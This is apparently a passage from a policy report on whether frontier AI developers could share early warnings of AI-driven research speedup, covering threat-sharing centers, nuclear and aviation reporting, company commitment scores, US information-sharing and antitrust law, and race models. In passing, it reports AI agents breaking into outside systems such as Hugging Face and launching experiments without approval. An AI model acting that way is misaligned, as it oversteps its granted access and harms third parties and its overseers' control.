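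That platform passes on whatever its customers' systems detect, so the recovery in 2024 is weak evidence that companies had become more willing to report attacks on themselves. But it suggests that sharing works better when nobody has to decide whether to send each report, as with the sensors in CRISP.

DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that in 2017 and 2018 the service grew but the quality of its information barely improved. Too few participants sent indicators, CISA had too few staff for training and outreach, and participants needed more context to act on what they received. DHS OIG (2022) reported much the same for 2019 and 2020, when participation was still rising.

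The inspector general blamed the later decline in participation largely on CISA. The Record quotes the inspector general's 2024 finding that the agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the participants who supply data. That may be part of the reason, but the free-rider model suggests participation also fell because each participant gets nearly the same feed whether or not it contributes, which better outreach would not change.

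A channel with five or six developers would be even more vulnerable to losing one contributor. Nobody could judge how well it worked by counting messages, because two warnings a year might mean that the channel was working as intended or that three members were hiding something.

### Members that read and don't contribute

For its 2025 report, DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and 10 replied, all private companies that said the service was useful. OIG didn't choose the participants at random, and companies that had lost interest were probably less likely to answer, so this is weak evidence that AIS helps. The low response rate may be better evidence of how much most participants cared.

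Surveys from the early years of ISACs were discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Some of those companies probably had no ISAC to join, so the second figure doesn't show that 90% of members reported nothing to their ISAC. But it is similar to the tenth of E-ISAC members who shared anything through the center's portal in 2019.

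The Department of Homeland Security's main threat-sharing platform had 55,609 active account holders. However, according to HSToday's *OIG*, an inspector general's report found that state, local and private partners often neglected the platform and relied on their own systems or commercial ones.

Mondaq reports a more favorable verdict from the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments, who found sharing under the 2015 sharing act adequate, with some barriers. They checked whether agencies had carried out the law, which is an easier test to pass than whether companies reported what they knew.

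It would be difficult to measure whether joining an ISAC reduces breaches. Companies that join tend to be larger and more careful than those that don't, and they may detect more of the breaches they have. Also, in the simplest version of the free-rider model, members use what they learn to spend less on security and have as many breaches as before. A study that found no drop in breaches would therefore not show that a center was useless, although it would disappoint a government that had promoted ISACs to make infrastructure safer.

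In banking, members who read reports but never contribute do little harm, because a bank that reports an attack loses almost nothing when another bank blocks the same address. By contrast, a developer that only reads speedup warnings learns how fast its rivals are going and reveals nothing about itself. A center could require every member to file a figure each quarter, even if nothing had changed, and cut off members that missed a filing. This would show which members had failed to report, but it would not ensure that the figures were true.

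### Nuclear plants and airline pilots

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has persuaded companies to reveal much more than most ISACs have. US nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants instead of waiting for members to report problems. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work, reads the records and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn how their peers have done.

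An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face colleagues who know it is one of the worst, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with the power to shut a plant, which it used at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already been pressing the plant's owner to improve, so peer pressure alone wasn't always enough.

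The utilities also had an unusually strong shared interest. After Three Mile Island they believed that one more serious accident could end nuclear power in the US, so every company had something to lose from its neighbor's mistakes. And they mostly weren't rivals, because each sold electricity in its own territory. AI developers have some of the same shared interest, since a catastrophe at one company would probably bring harsh rules for all of them, but they are rivals. An INPO-style team of rivals' engineers would learn exactly what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so an AI version would need inspectors from outside the industry.

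The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from individuals. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. This is probably the clearest example of the harm done when a company knows about a danger and its competitors don't.

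The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting safety problems in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the program in 1976, and the FAA kept funding it. NASA's analysts remove the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA has received more than a million reports and has used them to alert the industry to many hazards. Because pilots choose what to report, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

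Pilots report near misses because they gain something immediately and because the reports reveal no trade secrets. A similar program for AI research speedup would collect reports from engineers and give them some protection against dismissal. Anonymity would be harder to arrange than in aviation, because hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written any given report, while perhaps a few dozen people at one developer would know that its experiments had suddenly become three times as productive.

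NASA's program and INPO both gather information about problems separately from the authority that punishes them, and that authority has real power to punish. A voluntary exchange among AI developers would also be separate from any such authority, but there would be little power to punish developers, at least until a law set penalties for hiding a speedup.

### How AI developers have scored

In 2023, the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about AI risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

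Four indicators covered information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the easiest test by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the hardest test, through their testing agreements with the institute. Most companies found it much easier to join a group than to show that they had sent anything through it.

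These scores depend as much on what companies made public as on what they did. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence that they shared information, so a company that shared it privately could score zero. The research also predates the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, so the scores would probably be higher now, at least for the forum's members.

Forum members averaged 74% across all the commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Companies with larger safety teams may also have been more likely to join. Either way, the developers most likely to take part in a warning channel are those that already disclose the most, and the channel would receive the least information about the others.

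Companies' own safety policies are less reassuring. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, and the criteria come from much older industries. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

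Some of the weaknesses matter directly for warnings. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and don't make clear who decides. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. If nobody has the job of reporting a speedup, a worried research manager would have to persuade colleagues who would rather not tell competitors anything.

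Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to those of competitors. A warning that a rival had gone further could backfire by making such a company's own risks look more acceptable. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, so a company could drop a promise to report before there was any speedup to report.

### The time between learning and telling

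Even honest companies can be slow. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company told its employees that April, but the public didn't learn of the break-in until July 2024, from press reports. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers backed by the Chinese state were misusing its models, and it published an account two months later. Anthropic was reporting someone else's wrongdoing, which is easier than admitting a failure of one's own security.

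The only comparable dates for a research speedup also come from Anthropic. Its public announcement came nearly four months after its models plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The company was already measuring its speedup, but about a month passed before it wrote down its own estimate. METR's investigation took up most of the remaining time.

A research speedup, unlike a security incident, leaves no victim who could force a company to disclose it. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the victim had its own security staff and every reason to complain. Managers can also keep putting off a report about a speedup, because they can always tell themselves that another month of data would make the estimate more reliable.

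A center could shorten the delay by asking for rough early reports, as E-ISAC does, and by allowing members to correct them without embarrassment. It could also set a deadline, perhaps 14 days after internal estimates first exceed an agreed level. But the deadline would depend on a document that only the developer could see, and staff who wanted more time could avoid writing it. An evaluator inside the company would make such avoidance harder.

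### Who would be missing

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't include some of the companies whose warnings might matter most, such as xAI, which trains models close to the frontier. Ten of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored were outside the forum, but several of those, such as Palantir and Adobe, don't develop frontier models and would have little to report.

A small company could also matter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said at the time that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company like that could have a large speedup for years without releasing a model that outsiders could test.

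Chinese developers would almost certainly be absent at first. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all train advanced models, but none belongs to the forum, and none of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House is Chinese. American members would hesitate to tell a Chinese company that a particular method had tripled their research speed, and officials might forbid it. Chinese companies would be just as wary of telling American ones. But an American developer deciding whether to slow down would especially want to know how fast the Chinese companies were moving. Without them, the channel could give its members the false impression that every leading developer was reporting.

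Open models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a different problem. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models this way, and so does Mistral in France. Such a developer could honestly report its own speedup and still miss a larger one elsewhere, because another lab can download the model and use it to automate its research without telling anyone. No member would know about that speedup, so none could report it.

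## Whether US law would protect the exchange

A developer that wanted to send an early and honest warning would need its lawyers' approval. They would ask whether customers could use the notice in a lawsuit, whether a journalist could get it through a records request, and whether officials could act on it. Since 2015, a federal law has addressed these concerns fairly well for companies that share cyber threat information, but it probably doesn't cover a warning that AI research is speeding up. Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle, but mainly for warnings that go to rivals.

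### What the 2015 sharing act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that companies could share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government at little legal risk. Sharing is voluntary, and a company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In return, it gets several protections:

- Nobody can sue it for sharing the information in the way the act allows.
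- It can exchange threat information with competitors for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law.
- Federal and state agencies must withhold its information from public-records requests.
- Regulators can't use the information to regulate its lawful activities, although they can draw on it when they write general rules about information systems.

Sharing also doesn't waive legal privilege, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* The Gold Eagle clearinghouse relies on CISA 2015 to reassure companies that report software flaws.

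AI developers would particularly want the limit on regulators after the suspension of Mythos and Fable. If officials had learned of the jailbreak only through a report under the act, Anthropic could have argued that the act barred them from using it to restrict its models. But the limit applies only to information shared under the act, so officials who learned the same thing from another source could still act on it.

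To be protected against lawsuits, a company that reports to the government also generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, a condition that developers could easily miss. An engineer who phoned a contact at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, probably wouldn't be protected.

### Whether a speedup warning is a threat indicator

The act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify any of several things, including malicious scanning of a network, a security flaw, a method of exploiting one, a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in, and the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system or its data.

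The government's main sharing program uses a narrower working definition, which covers technical signs that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have happened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

In the invented notice, Company A reported a speedup of 2.4. Nobody had attacked Company A, and its own managers had authorized the use of AI that caused the speedup. A creative lawyer could try the catch-all, arguing that Company A's agents launch experiments without approval and that agents with that much freedom "may" break into other systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. This argument isn't absurd, but it works better for a description of what the agents can do than for the speedup figure, which nobody needs to identify a break-in.

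Even if a judge accepted the argument, the act doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Company A's forecast of a speedup of 3 by March looks a lot like competitive planning.

Some facts related to a speedup would qualify. If hackers tried to steal the model responsible for it, or if one of Company A's agents attacked an outside system, the company could report the attack under the act without disclosing its research pace, so recipients would learn about the danger but not how fast it was growing.

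A few experts read the act more broadly. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees "some merit" in the argument that its existing language could cover relevant research that AI developers share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the definitions could cover much of what AI requires, though he wants Congress to update them. Both were discussing safety and security in general, and neither claimed that the act covers research pace.

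### The lapses and the December deadline

Congress gave the act a ten-year term, and it expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. The bill that ended the shutdown revived the act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. The next spending law extended it through September 30, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The second was presumably a short gap around the end of January, before that spending law passed.

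In September, Congress extended the cyber information-sharing law to December 11, 2026, as part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Government funding runs out the same day, so the law could lapse a third time if there is another shutdown.

Most of Congress seems to want a longer renewal. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the act through fiscal 2035. One of them would also have protected companies retroactively for sharing during the first lapse. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked both bills. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters accuses him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials, CISA, which angered Paul by trying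 to influence how platforms moderated posts.

The best chance of renewal in 2026 is the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the act through 2035 and add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that section. The Senate had not begun debating its own version on the floor, after a vote to start failed 50–46 in July. By the second half of November, House and Senate negotiators were working on a common text, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some members of Congress want to attach Section 702, a surveillance law, to the same bill.

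As of late November, Congress had not renewed the act beyond December 11. Nothing in MeriTalk's account of Section 1706 suggests that renewal would extend the act's definitions to research speedup. Section 1706's AI provisions concern AI that companies use for cybersecurity.

### What the lapses did to sharing

Experts had warned that sharing would fall sharply without the act. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that without the act's explicit authorizations, the private exchange of threat information and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse." It also warned that the government could again lose track of how many attacks were happening, the problem that led Congress to pass the act.

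The evidence so far suggests a much smaller effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. His answer carries some weight because he wants Congress to renew the act and so had reason to report any damage he saw. But his members had already chosen to share and had a working system for it. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more. He also reported fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed that to cuts to staff and funding.

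There are no good figures on whether the lapses reduced sharing. The inspector general's data on Automated Indicator Sharing end in 2024, before the first lapse. Participation had already fallen sharply while the act was in force, so a further fall in 2025 would not necessarily be due to the lapses. The lapses were also short, and companies that expected Congress to restore the protections within weeks had little reason to dismantle their systems. A permanent expiry might do more harm.

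ISACs also worked for 16 years before the act existed. Members relied on contracts and on nobody having much reason to sue a bank for passing on a criminal's address. An AI channel would have contracts too, but competitors, customers and investors might want to sue over a speedup warning. The channel would also be new, and Daniel thinks legal uncertainty discourages new arrangements.

### Information about critical infrastructure

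An older law, the Homeland Security Act of 2002, protects some information that companies send to the government. The protected category, critical infrastructure information, covers non-public facts related to the security of infrastructure, such as a plant's weak points. A company sends these to the Department of Homeland Security with a written statement asking for protection.

Officials then have to withhold the information from federal and state records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither officials nor private plaintiffs can use it directly in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison. ISAOs, the broader category of sharing groups, can submit information for their members. This protection has no expiry date, unlike those in the 2015 sharing act.

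This law would still do little to protect acceleration warnings. Even if the government counted AI as critical infrastructure, it would be hard to describe a company's research pace as a fact about infrastructure security. The law doesn't cover information sent only to CAISI or an intelligence agency. It also contains no antitrust exemption, so it wouldn't shield a company from antitrust claims over sending the same notice to its rivals.

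Public-records requests would probably be manageable anyway. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A speedup estimate that Anthropic had removed from its public report would fit this exemption well. But the exemption only limits what the public can obtain, so it wouldn't stop an agency from using the estimate against the company that supplied it.

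### How antitrust law treats exchanges between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", or regardless of justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, considering how concentrated the industry is, whether the information is current or old, whether it identifies individual companies, and whether customers can see it too. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had told one another their latest prices on request, although they had no agreement on what to charge. Each company supplied its prices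 expecting the others to do the same. Company A similarly asks recipients of its notice to say within 14 days whether they see the same increase.

US agencies once offered health care providers a safe harbor for exchanging price and wage data, and its conditions suggest what enforcers found acceptable. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each figure, and none could supply more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, partly because they thought it was outdated.

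Five AI developers reporting through a neutral agent could narrowly have met the requirement on numbers, if each counted equally. But Company A's notice describes one company in the current quarter, and waiting three months would defeat much of the purpose of a warning. The most useful warning would therefore have failed the old test, though failing it didn't make an exchange illegal.

An exchange can also serve as evidence of a secret agreement. Suppose three recipients postpone training runs within a month of Company A's notice. Each may have decided alone, which is lawful, but a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed to slow down and cite the notice as proof that they had discussed it.

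On September 18, 2026, four subscribers brought such a case, on much weaker evidence, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is largely that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Endorsing an essay is very different from making a binding agreement, so the claim looks weak on these facts. It would look stronger if the plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain a series of confidential notices about how fast each company was moving.

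### Why research pace is more sensitive than an attack signature

An attack signature reveals almost nothing about the products of the bank that reports it. Mondaq lists model capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation among the subjects that carry more antitrust risk, because they can affect what rivals produce and when. A rival that knew Company A's speedup could estimate when Company A's next model would arrive. A low figure might harm customers just as much, because a rival that learned nobody was catching up could spend less on its own research.

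The antitrust risk is greatest when companies agree to act on the information. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls a coordinated pause perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A court could treat an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products as a limit on output, and courts usually condemn such limits per se.

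Developers might say they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

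The legal risk of a pause would depend on how companies arranged it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers pause work on a type of model once one developer's model fails a safety test. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a lot if the companies sign a formal agreement. He considers separate contracts with the same auditor more defensible, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A neutral agent for acceleration warnings would therefore be safer if it only reported figures and had no power to trigger pauses.

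The law firm Holland & Knight similarly advises that wording matters, because a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The problem for a warning channel is that the commitment and verification that make a pause more likely to hold also make an agreement easier to prove.

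These problems mostly disappear if a developer publishes its speedup or reports it only to officials, because it has then made no agreement with a competitor. They could return if officials passed the report on to rivals, because official approval alone doesn't make a private agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected one of the oil companies' defenses, that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices.

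### What guidance the companies have

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They had heard that lawyers were advising companies not to share with competitors. Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for sharing technical threats and vulnerabilities in AI, but doubts that it settles anything about development pace or release dates. The agencies based their reassurance on the information being technical and different from prices, costs and business plans, but a speedup figure is much closer to a business plan.

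The agencies also published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, promising not to challenge most collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would surely have exceeded that share, so the guidelines would have helped them mainly by explaining how enforcers reasoned. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

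In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. Several organizations, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked the agencies to address AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, indicated that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. It doesn't appear to have issued any by late November.

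A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The electricity industry's research institute got a favorable one in 2000 for a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. Reviews often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a sudden speedup, but developers could have the rules of a warning channel reviewed before anyone had a speedup to report. They could submit the notice template, the list of recipients and the limits on use.

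Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects joint research that companies register with the government. Courts must judge the research under the rule of reason, and the companies can limit any damages to actual losses. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, and it suits formal joint projects better than a phone call between researchers at rival companies.

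### The waiver Amodei sought

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate conversations between AI developers, or at least enable them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work. Other requests seem to have gone further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

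Current and former enforcers from both parties responded coolly. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao make the same charge. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.

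Woodward was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. According to Mondaq, he distinguished lawfully sharing information about threats from an exemption that might protect a cartel.

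These statements are encouraging for a company that wants to share a jailbreak. They are less useful for research speedup because none of the four, as reported, addressed how a company could share its research pace. Woodward can offer a meeting, but he can't prevent a subscriber from suing. Policy could also change under his successor. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

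### Distillation as a test case

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities at much lower cost. US developers accuse Chinese labs of doing this to their models without permission. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Schiff's office, Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

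Distillation should be an easy subject for rivals to discuss. They share an adversary, and the useful evidence is technical, such as which accounts were involved, where their traffic came from and how they behaved. A campaign that spreads its requests over several developers may look harmless to each of them. In April, the White House promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

Still, Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article quotes this testimony as evidence that antitrust fears are blocking useful work.

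It is unclear whether the 2015 sharing act covers distillation. Someone who opens thousands of fake accounts to copy a model might be making an unauthorized effort to take confidential information, which the act would treat as a cybersecurity threat. But the act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service or a consumer license. A Chinese lab could argue that it paid for its accounts and only used the answers in a way Anthropic's terms forbid. For reasons like this, Daniel wants Congress to add definitions for distillation.

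The possible responses to a warning raise harder legal questions than the exchange of evidence. If several US companies had models of similar ability and only one limited its model to trusted partners, Chinese labs could distill another company's model. Limiting access would therefore work only if the companies did it together, and a court might see joint limits as a restriction on output.

If lawyers are this nervous about distillation, they would be more nervous about research speedup, where the shared facts describe the companies themselves. But the article in Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and legal risk is a convenient reason for not helping a rival. The same companies have exchanged jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities under the forum's agreement without any new exemption. Woodward's offer of a meeting gives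 them an easy way to show that the law is the obstacle.

### A bill that mentions self-improving AI

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go further than the 2015 sharing act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about the AI risks it lists. The list includes AI that autonomously improves AI, or substantially helps to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons.

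This bill is the closest US lawmakers have come to protecting an acceleration warning. Company A could argue that its agents substantially help AI to improve itself, and that loss of control is more likely because people review far fewer of the agents' code changes than before. A rival could answer that the work is not autonomous because Company A's researchers still direct it. Information about a speedup with strong oversight might not qualify, because the bill protects information about the danger, not about the pace alone.

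The bill would also let companies agree to delay training or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The government would have to withhold that notice from public-records requesters. The July bill explicitly mentions agreements, while an earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered as a House amendment, covered exchanges of information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to reduce risks through delays, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

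The bill's conditions are strict. A company would have to act in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve a purpose the bill doesn't cover. A company that received a warning would have to use it only for security and maintain internal controls against other uses. The bill would not permit exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 sharing act, it doesn't rule out exchanges about competitive planning, and that omission would help Company A with its forecast.

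The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it met these conditions. This defense would do more to help the company win than to prevent the lawsuit. The Justice Department could also get a court order against an exchange or delay that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by helping a foreign competitor catch up.

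The bill is narrower than the 2015 act in some ways. It deals only with antitrust, so it wouldn't stop investors from suing over what a warning revealed, or regulators from using a speedup report against the company that sent it. A channel that included the government would still need the protections Hersman proposed or similar ones.

The bill doesn't seem close to passing. The House version had not moved past referral to the Judiciary Committee by late August, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators had earlier secured a narrow AI exemption in the defense bill, Gold reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but the exemption doesn't appear to have survived the negotiations.

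### Whether an exemption is needed

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks Congress should provide some protection. His main argument is that most safety collaborations might survive in court, but companies won't start them if their lawyers can't predict the result. He suggests amending the joint research law to allow output limits that companies can link to a specific safety risk, or creating a new exemption modeled on the 2015 sharing act. He rejects a general exemption for AI companies, whose industry he considers worryingly concentrated.

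Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane made the case for Schiff and Banks's bill, also in Just Security. They argue that guidance from the agencies would help but would not bind private plaintiffs or states. They cite the history of cyber sharing, in which companies remained uncertain after the 2014 policy statement and Congress passed the 2015 sharing act 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane's institute advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

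For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another conceded that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation but didn't think this justified another special rule.

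One contributor gave the best reason to doubt that existing law is enough. To approve a slowdown, agencies or courts would have to weigh lost competition against public safety, which the *Professional Engineers* decision may not allow. The contributor still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily as technology changes. But if the law doesn't let courts consider safety, guidance can't change that. Federal enforcers can only use it to promise that they won't sue.

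Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Much of the disagreement goes away if warnings and slowdowns are treated separately. Existing law probably allows a modest warning, in which an evaluator tells developers that one of them has passed a speedup of 2 but leaves out forecasts, methods and training plans. A review letter could make lawyers fairly comfortable with that. An agreement to slow down in response is much harder to defend, and only Congress could remove most of the risk. Felstead prefers a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a defined threshold, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring and so wouldn't need an exemption to slow down together.

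The table shows roughly how the law treats different kinds of information. Its antitrust judgments assume that rivals exchange the information without a special exemption. The 2015 sharing act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

| Information | 2015 sharing act | Antitrust risk | Schiff and Banks's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious address or file signature | Covered | Very low | Adds little |
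| Jailbreak, or an AI agent's attack on an outside system | Probably covered | Low | Probably covered if it could lead to a listed harm |
| Accounts suspected of distillation | Uncertain | Low for the evidence, higher for joint limits on access | Covered if a country such as China is behind it and the threat to national security is significant |
| Combined speedup of several developers | Probably not covered | Low to moderate, because there are so few developers | Covered only if linked to a listed harm |
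| One developer's current speedup | Probably not covered | Moderate | Covered only if linked to a listed harm |
| Forecasts of speedup, training plans and release dates | Not covered | High | Uncertain, because a company would have to prove that it had almost no commercial purpose |
| Agreement to delay training or release | Not covered | Very high, and possibly illegal per se | Covered after written notice to the Justice Department |

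## What recipients would do with a warning

A bank warned about a malicious address can block it, but a developer that learns a rival's research has doubled in speed has no equivalent step. It could slow down, which would reduce the danger only if the rival slowed too. It could speed up, which is what the sender would fear most. It could also tighten the safeguards on its own research systems or carry on as before.

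Formal models of technology races help predict how recipients would respond to a warning. The models differ on whether rivals who know more about each other take greater risks, and the reasons they differ are directly relevant to designing a warning.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster that hits every team.

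For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7 and loses to a weaker team with capability 1 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

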